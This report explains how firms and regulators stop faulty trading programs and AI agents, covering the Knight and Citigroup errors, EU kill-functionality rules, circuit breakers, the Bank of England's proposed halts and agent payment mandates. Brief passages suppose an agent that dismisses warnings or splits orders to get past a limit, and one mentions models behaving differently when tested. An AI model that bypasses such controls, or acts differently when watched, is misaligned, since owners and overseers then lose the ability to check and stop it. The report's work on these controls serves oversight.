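Automatic controls stopped $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, although $7 billion of that was partly luck, because the system rejected those orders over missing data and a market holiday. The trading algorithm was also spreading the sales over the whole day, so it had sold only a small part of the basket when the trader cancelled it 14 minutes later. The $1.4 billion it sold was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares, and the error cost Citigroup $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

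Supervisors normally override a system to correct its mistakes, but here a person made the mistake and then overrode the safeguard against it, possibly out of habit. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on a Citigroup desk had explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had also found that year that nobody monitored how traders overrode soft blocks.

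Hard blocks work only if somebody sets them sensibly. Citigroup's London desk had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could in principle reach almost $700 billion without triggering it. Its New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion at the time of the London error. The same control in London would have cancelled the entire order, and Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error. Citigroup also had a control that suspended sales of a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the March 2020 market turmoil and never reviewed it.

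The staff who monitored for such errors did not catch this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them, while its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed the error only at 09:07, while checking the record of another trade, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders. A separate team e-mailed the covering desk about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

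In May 2021, a Citigroup program ran out of control much as Knight's had, generating about 600 orders a second in one stock. Staff had asked for one redundant check to be switched off, and a software bug had also disabled the control that catches duplicate orders. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled control would have sent it. The exchange spotted the orders at 14:27. Citigroup's IT team asked a trading desk for approval before cancelling them, and the flow had ended by 14:45. At 600 orders a second, the program could have generated about 650,000 more in those 18 minutes. If the IT team had had the authority to stop the program before telling the desk, it could have ended the flow sooner.

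### What carries over to AI agents

Neither case involved a system that learns. Power Peg followed fixed rules and Citigroup's trader typed a number into the wrong field, so neither case shows how often AI agents will make mistakes or whether they will try to get around a stop. The cases are also a skewed sample, because regulators publish the failures they punish, and a firm that stops a faulty program within ten seconds has little reason to disclose it.

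The Knight case can show only what happens after an instruction has left the program. An exchange executes an order the same way whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI model chose it. An agent's own buying could therefore distort the prices at which its owner later has to sell, as Knight's did.

An agent's mistakes would probably be harder to detect. Power Peg made the same mistake thousands of times, so a program that compared shares bought with shares ordered could have caught it. An agent might misread each invoice differently, which would make a spending cap more important.

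Rolling back an agent could go wrong much as Knight's rollback did. Suppose a company's agent immediately pays any invoice labelled "priority". The company changes the agent's instructions so that the label means "ask a manager first", and staff start putting it on every suspicious invoice. The new version then develops an unrelated fault, and an engineer restores the old one, which immediately pays every suspicious invoice in the queue. To avoid this, the engineer would have to cut off the agent's access to payments before changing anything, and check the queue before restoring that access.

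An AI agent might handle Citigroup's pop-up better than the trader did, since it could read all 711 warnings in seconds. But if it had made the same mistake about the amount, it could also decide the warnings were routine and dismiss them. It could not dismiss a limit enforced by the payment service itself, which would refuse any transfer above that amount.

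## Kill functionality in EU and US trading rules

Since January 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency stop for their orders. The requirement is in Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. Article 12 is probably the most specific stop requirement in financial law. The UK kept a copy of RTS 6 when it left the EU.

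Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all of the trading venues (exchanges or similar markets) it is connected to. An order is unexecuted while nobody has traded against it. Suppose a firm offers to buy 10,000 shares at €20 when the market price is €20.10. The order waits at the exchange until sellers accept €20 or the firm withdraws it. If the firm has already bought 4,000 shares, it can cancel only the order for the remaining 6,000.

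The duty covers orders from the firm's traders, desks and any clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Staff can then cancel a faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. A company whose AI agents all trade under one login could not do this, so each agent would need its own identifier.

*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, allows a firm to combine switches and procedures, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. The firm does not need a single button wired to every system.

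RTS 6 lets the firm choose who makes that decision. The firm must have a policy on using the kill functionality, and its compliance staff must always have either direct access to it or contact with someone who has that access.

Firms must also test every year that these controls can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. An emergency stop can itself produce heavy traffic, because a firm that cancels 50,000 orders one at a time sends 50,000 messages. The message limit that RTS 6 requires also counts cancellations, so the firm has to make sure that the limit does not block its own stop.

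### Limits that work without a decision

Kill functionality depends on somebody noticing a fault and deciding to act. RTS 6 therefore also requires automatic checks on each order before it reaches the market. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits block orders that are unusually large in value or number of shares. Firms must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it, much as a spending cap has to include payments that have been sent but not completed.

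RTS 6 also requires a throttle that counts how many times an algorithm has executed the same strategy. After a preset number, the trading system switches off and stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A throttle set at 1,000 trades would have stopped Knight Capital's router in less than a second at its average trading rate. RTS 6 does not list what the staff member must check before restarting the system.

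A firm may still send an order that these controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This is much stricter than the process at Citigroup, where the trader dismissed 646 warnings with a single click.

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time while the firm is sending orders. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. In five seconds, Knight made an average of 7,400 trades and took on about $12 million of new positions. The people who receive the alert must act "as soon as possible", with no deadline in seconds, so RTS 6 limits part of the detection time in the exposure formula but not the decision time. An agent that buys the wrong share in ordinary amounts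 might not trigger an alert.

### When the exchange cancels the orders

A firm that loses its connection to an exchange, or revokes its agent's credentials too soon, may be unable to cancel its own orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the companion rules for trading venues, therefore requires exchanges to have their own stop mechanism.

An exchange must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself. It must also be able to cancel orders when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading or a member. Cancelling duplicates would help if an agent received no confirmation of an order and sent it repeatedly.

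Completed trades are harder to undo. Under the same article, an exchange can cancel or revoke transactions when its trading system or volatility controls malfunction. This does not cover trades that a member's agent makes by mistake while the exchange is working normally. MiFID II separately requires exchanges to be able to cancel or correct trades in exceptional cases, but a firm cannot count on an exchange to do so.

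As of December 2024, Better Regulation's legal database entry *Article 12 Kill functionality* listed no changes to the firms' duty since January 2018. The EU's database lists the European Commission's rules for trading venues as in force. ESMA has proposed replacing those rules with RTS 7a, which would add requirements for automatic trading pauses, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

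### The American rule starts from access to the market

The closest American equivalent is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke. The SEC adopted it in 2010, and it applies to brokers and dealers that have access to an exchange or give customers access, whether a person or a program chose the order.

A broker must have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an abnormal price or size and orders that look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer cannot raise its own limit.

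| | RTS 6 (EU) | Rule 15c3-5 (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct access | Brokers and dealers with market access |
| Orders already at the exchange | The firm must be able to cancel all of them at once | No explicit duty to have a kill switch |
| New orders | Limits on price, value, volume, messages and repeated executions | Limits on credit or capital, price and size, and a check for duplicates |
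| Speed of warning | Alerts within five seconds | Surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately |
| Annual check | Risk managers assess the controls and senior management approves the report | The chief executive certifies the controls |
| Positions left after a stop | The firm must have arrangements for managing them, but may choose what these are | No specific duty |

A firm that trades through agents would want both the US and EU controls, because they would stop a runaway agent at different points. Under the US rule, the broker rejects the next order once the agent reaches its threshold, but orders already waiting at the exchange can still trade. The EU's kill functionality cancels those waiting orders, but only after someone decides to use it.

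### What remains after the orders are gone

Article 12 does not cover what a firm should do with trades it has already made, but other parts of RTS 6 partly address this. A firm's continuity plan must include ways to manage outstanding orders and positions, and staff who respond to an alert may have to carry out "an orderly withdrawal from the market". The European Commission did not specify how much exposure may remain, for how long, or who should manage it.

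A firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. This requirement protects the market more than the firm, because a firm that stopped its agent and then held a losing position for a week might not disturb anyone else's trading.

Cancelling all the agent's orders can increase a firm's risk, because some waiting orders limit losses, such as an instruction to sell a share if its price falls below €18. ESMA's "any subset" wording would allow staff to keep those orders, but only if the firm's records show what each order is for. Article 12 requires a firm to record who or what is responsible for an order, but not its purpose.

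### A half-hedged position

Suppose an agent buys €10 million of shares and starts selling €10 million of index futures as a hedge. It has sold €4 million of futures when somebody uses the kill functionality, which cancels the unexecuted order for the other €6 million. The firm now has €6 million of unhedged shares, and a 3% fall in the market would cost it €180,000.

The firm can leave the position alone, complete the hedge by selling another €6 million of futures, or close the position by selling all the shares and buying back the futures. The table assumes that shares and futures move together exactly and that every trade costs 0.5% of its value. It uses today's prices to calculate the cost of closing positions later.

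| Choice | Cost now | Loss if the market falls 3% | Cost of closing the rest later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | €0 | €180,000 | €70,000 | €250,000 |
| Hedge | €30,000 | €0 | €100,000 | €130,000 |
| Flatten | €70,000 | €0 | €0 | €70,000 |

Flattening costs €70,000 because the firm has to trade €14 million: €10 million of shares and €4 million of futures. If the firm will have to sell the shares eventually, keeping them for now saves no trading costs and amounts to a bet on the market. A 3% rise would earn €180,000.

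Hedging is the better choice if the firm wants to keep the shares, because it then pays €30,000 to finish what the agent had started. But the staff may not yet know whether the agent should have bought the shares at all. They could first sell €6 million of them, which would also cost €30,000. The firm would then have €4 million of shares against €4 million of futures, and closing both positions later would bring the total cost to €70,000, the same as flattening at once. But if the agent turned out to have been right, the firm would have to buy the €6 million of shares again.

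The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of 0.5%. If selling in a hurry raised it to 1.5%, flattening would cost €210,000, more than the firm would lose in the 3% fall.

A person would usually have time to make this choice. If the shares typically move 1% in an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, the €6 million position will typically gain or lose about €6,000 in five minutes and €21,000 in an hour. The five-minute figure is less than the cost of any trade in the table. Cancelling the orders is much more urgent, because a faulty agent may send thousands more in those five minutes. It therefore makes sense to automate the cancellation and leave the decision about the position to a person.

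That division works less well when prices fall quickly. A 4% fall, about as large as the one during Citigroup's mistaken sales, would cost the firm in the example €240,000. If it happened within minutes, only a rule the firm had written beforehand would be fast enough. The firm could, for example, have a simple program sell futures whenever a stop leaves more than €1 million unhedged.

Such a program must act on the firm's actual position. If €2 million of the futures order trades while the cancellation is on its way to the exchange, only €4 million remains unhedged, and selling €6 million of futures would leave the firm exposed to a rise in the market instead. The program should therefore wait until the exchange has confirmed what traded and what it cancelled. The firm should have this information, because RTS 6 requires it to be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time.

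The obvious candidates for this role are the trader in charge and the independent risk function, since both should already be watching. The trader probably knows better how to sell the shares at low cost, but may be reluctant to admit that the agent was wrong to buy them. It seems sensible to let the risk function decide how much exposure may stay open and the trader decide how to reach that level. They would need to agree on this beforehand.

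### Does an agent based on a language model count?

RTS 6 applies to algorithmic trading. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that MiFID II defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether and when to send the order, its price and its quantity. Software that only chooses the venue for an order does not count.

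Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA's definition of an algorithm appears to cover trading agents built on language models. ESMA's supervisory briefing of February 2026 defines an algorithm as "a computerised set of instructions or rules" that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order. A language model arguably follows no trading rules, because it produces text from patterns it learned in training. However, ESMA counts strategies driven by machine learning, and the controlling program that turns the model's text into an order is ordinary software.

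The rules depend on what the agent contributes to the order. Applying ESMA's reading to five arrangements gives these results:

| What the agent does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| It suggests a share, and a trader works out the order and enters it by hand | No |
| It passes on an order after a person has set every parameter | No |
| It drafts an order with a price and quantity, and a trader approves it | Yes |
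| It produces a signal that a conventional program turns into orders | Yes |
| It chooses an order and sends it | Yes |

A firm cannot avoid RTS 6 by having a trader click "approve" on each of the agent's orders because, in ESMA's view, the algorithm has still determined their parameters. ESMA also wants firms to consider the risks of trading signals produced by generative AI when designing their pre-trade limits.

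ESMA notes that its briefing is not binding. The briefing's broad language can also hide the limits of the rules, which concern orders sent to trading venues. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many asset managers have no direct connection to a venue. An asset manager's agent that sends orders to a broker might fall outside RTS 6 while the broker falls under it. AI used for trading is also not currently high-risk under the EU AI Act, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

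For firms that RTS 6 does cover, ESMA's expectations are awkward to apply to language models. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. ESMA also warns that many small changes can add up to a material one. A firm that rents its model from an AI company would presumably have to retest its agent whenever that company changed the model, and would need to know about each change. ESMA also expects algorithms to be explainable, which CMS doubts is possible for many AI tools.

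A firm that uses somebody else's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the provider's consent or help. If an agent's model runs on another company's computers, the agent's owner can meet this requirement by cutting off the agent's access to the market, but not by asking that company to switch off the model.

ESMA also expects firms to prevent traders from getting around a hard block by splitting an order. It therefore wants limits on the original order and on the running total of its parts, as well as on each part. An agent whose €6 million order is rejected for exceeding a €5 million maximum might try two orders of €3 million without intending to evade the limit. ESMA recommends building hard blocks into the algorithm where possible, but a language model may not reliably follow a limit in its instructions, so the limit would be safer in a separate gateway.

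### How well firms apply the rules

After the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which followed an error by Citigroup, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were not always robust.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The regulator read their self-assessments, requested data, met with the firms and concluded that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

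The weaknesses had more to do with who was responsible. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned their controls, and some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. If one of those algorithms malfunctioned, staff might have to find out whom to call while it kept trading. Some firms that used outside algorithms had a poor understanding of how the supplier had developed them and relied on the supplier's simulation tests. A firm whose agent runs on another company's model could easily end up in the same position.

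The FCA required two of the firms to formally attest that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA published no findings on AI or kill functionality, so the review is better evidence about limits on orders than about how quickly a firm could withdraw them.

### A household customer's agent

Suppose a customer connects her own AI agent to her account at an online broker, and the agent chooses every parameter of an order to buy €2,000 of shares. RTS 6 places its duties mainly on investment firms, and a private person managing her own savings is generally not one, so nobody requires her to have kill functionality.

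The broker's duties depend on how the order reaches the market. With direct electronic access, a client sends orders to an exchange under the broker's trading code. The broker must check these orders against limits that only the broker can change, and must be able to stop them and withdraw the client's access. If the client is not an investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for compliance. EU rules count access as direct only if the client can control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market, so most household customers do not have it.

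It is less clear who is responsible for RTS 6 when a customer's agent trades through an ordinary account. Under ESMA's briefing, the firm that executes an order is responsible if the order came from an algorithm operated by "another market participant". Read broadly, this would include the customer's agent. CMS finds it unclear how the principle would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant only arrangements in which one firm outsources trading to another. A broker that only passes the order to another firm for execution is not engaged in algorithmic trading.

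Many brokers may fall under RTS 6 anyway because of their own software, for example if it splits customers' orders into smaller ones. Their kill functionality must then cover customers' orders as well. The broker would know which customer was responsible for an order, but might not know whether she or her agent had placed it. It could cancel every order from her account, including those she had entered herself. A separate key for the agent would let the broker tell the agent's orders from hers.

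In the United States, the customer's order would have to pass the checks of whichever broker had access to the exchange, because Rule 15c3-5 applies no matter who or what chose the order. Those checks exist mainly to protect the broker and the market, so an agent that put all of a customer's savings into one company through 40 small orders might not break any of the broker's limits.

To stop the agent, she would have to revoke its key, cancel any waiting orders in the broker's app, and then decide whether to keep the shares. If the agent traded through three brokers, she would have to do this three times.

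## Market-wide trading halts and the proposal to extend them to AI

A firm that uses its kill functionality has to know which of its programs is at fault, or stop them all. A circuit breaker, which is an automatic pause in trading, works without anyone identifying the faulty program. An exchange sets the trigger in advance, usually a price move, and once it occurs nobody can trade, including people whose programs are working properly. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6% in a day. In June 2026 the Bank of England asked whether markets full of AI agents need something similar.

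### A five-second pause in 2010

The best evidence that a very short halt can help comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

Share prices were already falling that afternoon. At 2:32 a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

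If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500. But high volume did not mean that many people wanted to own the contracts, because high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds, were largely passing them to one another. In 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

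The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in it for five seconds. The exchange had designed this pause for moments when falling prices trigger automatic sell orders, which push prices down further and trigger more sell orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it kept selling until about 2:51 while the price recovered. The pause seems to have worked without stopping the program that had added so much to the selling. Five seconds is too short for people to work out what happened, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving buy orders time to arrive. It is impossible to tell from one event what the price would have done without the pause.

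The pause covered only the futures. In the share market, many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused at once that most of the buyers disappeared. Some sell orders were then filled at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been worth about $40, briefly sold for a cent.

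Most prices had recovered by 3:00. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but not someone who had sold for $17. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the crash, so nobody buying during it could know which trades would stand.

### Price bands and index thresholds

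The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which was down about 9% at its lowest. US exchanges have since lowered the threshold, moved it to the S&P 500 and added price bands for individual shares.

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| A large company's share stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
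| The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% | All US share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% | All US share trading stops for the rest of the day |

The band for most large companies extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $50, nobody can buy or sell it below $47.50 or above $52.50. The band moves with the average, so a share can still fall a long way if it falls slowly. Smaller companies and very cheap shares have wider bands. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

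The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the S&P 500 still closed 12% down. A pause may help when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly missing, but investors with a good reason to sell will still have it when trading resumes.

### More than a thousand halts in one day

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, according to a research note that SEC staff published that December. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

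Normally, trading firms keep a fund's price close to the value of what it holds. Suppose each share in a fund represents $100 of stocks but trades at $95. A firm can buy the fund, sell the stocks and earn about $5, and its buying pushes the fund's price back up. To do this, the firm must know what the stocks are worth and be able to sell them. That morning many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange opened late and the price bands had halted others, so trading firms offered much lower prices for the funds or stopped trading them. The funds' prices then hit their own bands, causing more halts.

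The biggest fund tracking the S&P 500 was down about 8% at its lowest point, while a rival fund holding essentially the same shares was down about 26%. The bands also held back the recovery, because a fund rebounding from a price that was far too low could hit its upper band and stop trading again. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt, and now widen the permitted price range in steps until buyers and sellers can agree on a price.

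The halts spread the trouble, although the late openings and the heavy selling would have made funds hard to price anyway. Each halt was based on the price of only one security, while the trading firms needed the prices of hundreds at once. An AI agent that hedges one security with another would have the same difficulty if a halt covered only one of them.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

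If enough investors rush to sell before a market-wide trading halt, they can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6% and an investor has to raise cash within the hour. If the index falls another percentage point, trading will stop for 15 minutes, so she sells now.

Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), and Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) with a different model, in which prices become more volatile near the threshold and so are more likely to reach it. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth trading day, prices triggered the first halt within 15 minutes of the opening and reached the second threshold within minutes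 of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

Studies of ordinary trading are more divided. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices on Taiwan's exchange accelerated as they approached their upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that the mere possibility of a pause on the US exchange Nasdaq changed how people traded. Pauses helped the market find a new price, but trading was more volatile and more expensive afterwards.

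The rush to trade before a halt probably depends largely on what happens after the market reaches the threshold. In Spain, reaching it triggered an auction lasting a few minutes, in which people could still trade. In China, investors who hadn't traded before the second threshold had to wait until the next day. AI agents could make the rush worse because they can read the exchange's rules and calculate how close the market is to a halt. If agents had to stop trading while people could continue, their owners would have more reason to leave the market early.

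### What the Bank of England has and has not proposed

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in a letter that lawmakers published in April. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), she wrote that the Bank was running simulations that would focus on "herding", in which agents all sell together and deepen a fall in prices.

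In her speech of 30 June, Breeden said the Bank's simulation work could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. It could also explore whether markets are resilient enough without them, and whether developers could build public policy objectives into agents' goals.

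The proposal is still a research question and not yet a policy. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* listed market-wide halts among "measures under consideration", which is firmer than what Breeden said. She did not say what would trigger a halt, who would operate it, which markets it would cover, or whether it would stop all trading or only trading by AI agents. A market-wide halt would be a bigger change in London than in New York, because the London Stock Exchange pauses trading in individual shares and has no equivalent of the S&P 500 thresholds.

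Breeden expressed doubts about having a person check every action, and also said that regulators wrote their frameworks without autonomous agents in mind. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group that advises the Bank and the FCA noted that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents. Faster agents also leave people less time to decide whether to use a kill switch. A market-wide halt would avoid waiting for a person to decide only if it were automatic.

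In the following months, officials spoke more about the dangers of AI trading than about the proposed halt. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, wrote in September that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention" should come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

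The committee's November assessment examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank published its half-yearly Financial Stability Report on 26 November. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, describe its warnings about AI companies' debts, cyber attacks and cloud outages, but mention no plan to halt trading by AI. At the start of December, the questions Breeden left open in June still had no public answer.

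### Simulating agents that trade alike

Project Logos is the simulation work that Breeden described. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, runs it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will build a simulated market in which agents based on large language models (LLMs) manage portfolios. They will compare these with fixed-rule agents under the same controlled conditions and look for what makes agents' decisions more or less alike. According to the project's one-page outline, also titled *Project Logos*, they will also study how stress amplifies this behaviour and which interventions could change it. BIS's project page, updated in June 2026, listed the work as ongoing and gave no results.

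*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published in the European Central Bank's research bulletin in May, reports results from a separate simulation in which AI agents played investors in a mutual fund. Each agent decided whether to stay invested or redeem its shares with the fund for cash. Redeeming brought a small but certain payment. Staying could bring more, but it brought nothing if the fund failed, and enough redemptions could make it fail.

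In a very weak economy, the fund failed whatever the investors did, and in a very strong one, it survived even if they all redeemed. In between, an investor did better by doing what everyone else did, whether that was staying or redeeming.

The researchers tested two kinds of AI. The first used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action tends to earn. These agents all redeemed, even when the economy was strong enough that redeeming was pointless. Whenever a fund failed during training, the agents lowered the value they placed on staying. They then redeemed more often and had fewer chances to learn that staying was usually fine.

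The LLM agents never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range, identical agents with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed. When the researchers gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, their beliefs converged and they took the same action. The Q-learning agents did not respond to this information.

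The LLM agents behaved less uniformly than the Q-learning agents, and new information made them more alike. This complicates the usual worry that agents built on the same model will all do the same thing. To predict herding, regulators therefore need to know how the agents learned and what information they receive, as well as how many firms rent the same model.

Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers may be needed to curb excessive selling, but they did not report testing one. Their game also had no exchange. Mutual fund investors redeem their shares directly with the fund, so a halt in share trading would not stop them. The fund would have to suspend redemptions.

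*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put LLMs into a trading experiment that economists had long run with people. The LLMs kept prices closer to the asset's underlying value and produced smaller bubbles. A simulation that fills a market with LLMs may therefore miss the panic that people would add, and real markets will contain both people and LLMs for some time.

### What a halt for AI would have to detect

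Existing circuit breakers trigger on price alone, but a halt aimed at AI agents would require knowing which orders came from them and whether the agents were behaving alike in a dangerous way. It would also have to act before prices fell far enough to trigger an ordinary circuit breaker, because otherwise it would add little.

EU rules already require members of an exchange to mark orders generated by algorithms and to identify the algorithm. An exchange would then know that a program had chosen an order, but not whether the program used an LLM or which one. Two firms could register different algorithms that both relied on the same rented model. According to Legal 500, the UK's FCA has said it will work on a framework for agents in finance that covers agent identity, although this is mainly about agents acting for customers.

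The effect of a halt also depends heavily on how AI trading is defined. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. That seems high unless it includes fairly simple programs. A halt that covered all of this trading would amount to closing the market, while one that covered only agents that run on LLMs and place orders themselves would currently affect very little trading.

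Detecting common behaviour is harder still. If a bank announces a huge loss, a thousand agents may sell its shares within a second, and all of them may be right. In a hypothetical example, a detector checks the market every five minutes and wrongly reports dangerous herding 1% of the time. A US trading day has 78 five-minute periods and a year has about 250 trading days, so the detector would cause around 195 false halts a year. To cut that to one a year, its error rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000 checks. By comparison, the S&P 500 thresholds halted trading on four days in 2020. A false halt can also do harm, as in 2015.

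Breeden's condition, that faulty AI models have caused a meltdown, is even harder to meet, because somebody would have to establish the cause, and the joint report on the 2010 crash took almost five months. A meltdown can also happen without a fault. The fund company's program in 2010 sold 9% of the volume, as intended, and the Q-learning agents were behaving as they had learned to in training.

Stopping only AI agents could also make a fall worse. Suppose people and agents together want to sell €100 million of shares and buy €80 million, a gap of €20 million. If agents account for €50 million of the selling and €64 million of the buying, halting them leaves €50 million of sell orders and €16 million of buy orders, so the gap grows to €34 million. If agents were selling more than they were buying, the same halt would help. The exchange would need to know which was true at that moment before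 halting only agents, but a halt on everyone doesn't require that information.

Regulators may find it easier to detect herding by testing agents before they trade than by watching live trading. *Artificial intelligence and stability*, a VoxEU column, argues that financial authorities should acquire AI systems that can interface directly with those of financial firms. A regulator could then present the same hypothetical crisis to 50 firms' agents and see how many would sell. If 45 did, it could ask those firms to lower their limits or vary their strategies. However, agents may not behave in a test as they would with real money, and Breeden mentioned evidence that some models behave differently when tested.

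For now, the most practical form of the proposal is probably an ordinary price-based halt in markets that lack one, applied to all traders and coordinated between related markets. It would need no definition of AI and would also apply to crashes caused by people. But it would not cover everything agents do with money. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that agents moving customers' deposits at great speed could accelerate a bank run, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. An exchange has no power to pause those withdrawals, because they are payments.

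## Payments made by AI agents: mandates, revocation and finality

An agent can pay only with somebody's permission to spend, so revoking that permission stops it from making new payments. What happens to payments already sent depends on the payment method. A supplier in the euro area receives an instant transfer within ten seconds, whereas a buyer may be able to dispute a card payment months later.

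### How an agent gets permission

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of technical rules that lets an agent prove to sellers and payment companies that a person authorised a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for passwordless login.

The proof is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or pay. Changing a mandate invalidates its signature, so a seller can check it without trusting the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants a particular pair of trainers for at most $200 and does not want to be present for the purchase:

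1. The agent drafts one mandate that names the shoe and the shop, and another that limits the payment to $200.
2. The customer reads and approves both on a screen that no language model controls. AP2 calls these mandates "open", because the agent has not yet settled on a purchase. They contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and the shop signs the basket. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for exactly that basket and amount.
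4. The company that holds the customer's card details compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If they match, it issues a token, a substitute for the card number that is tied to this purchase.
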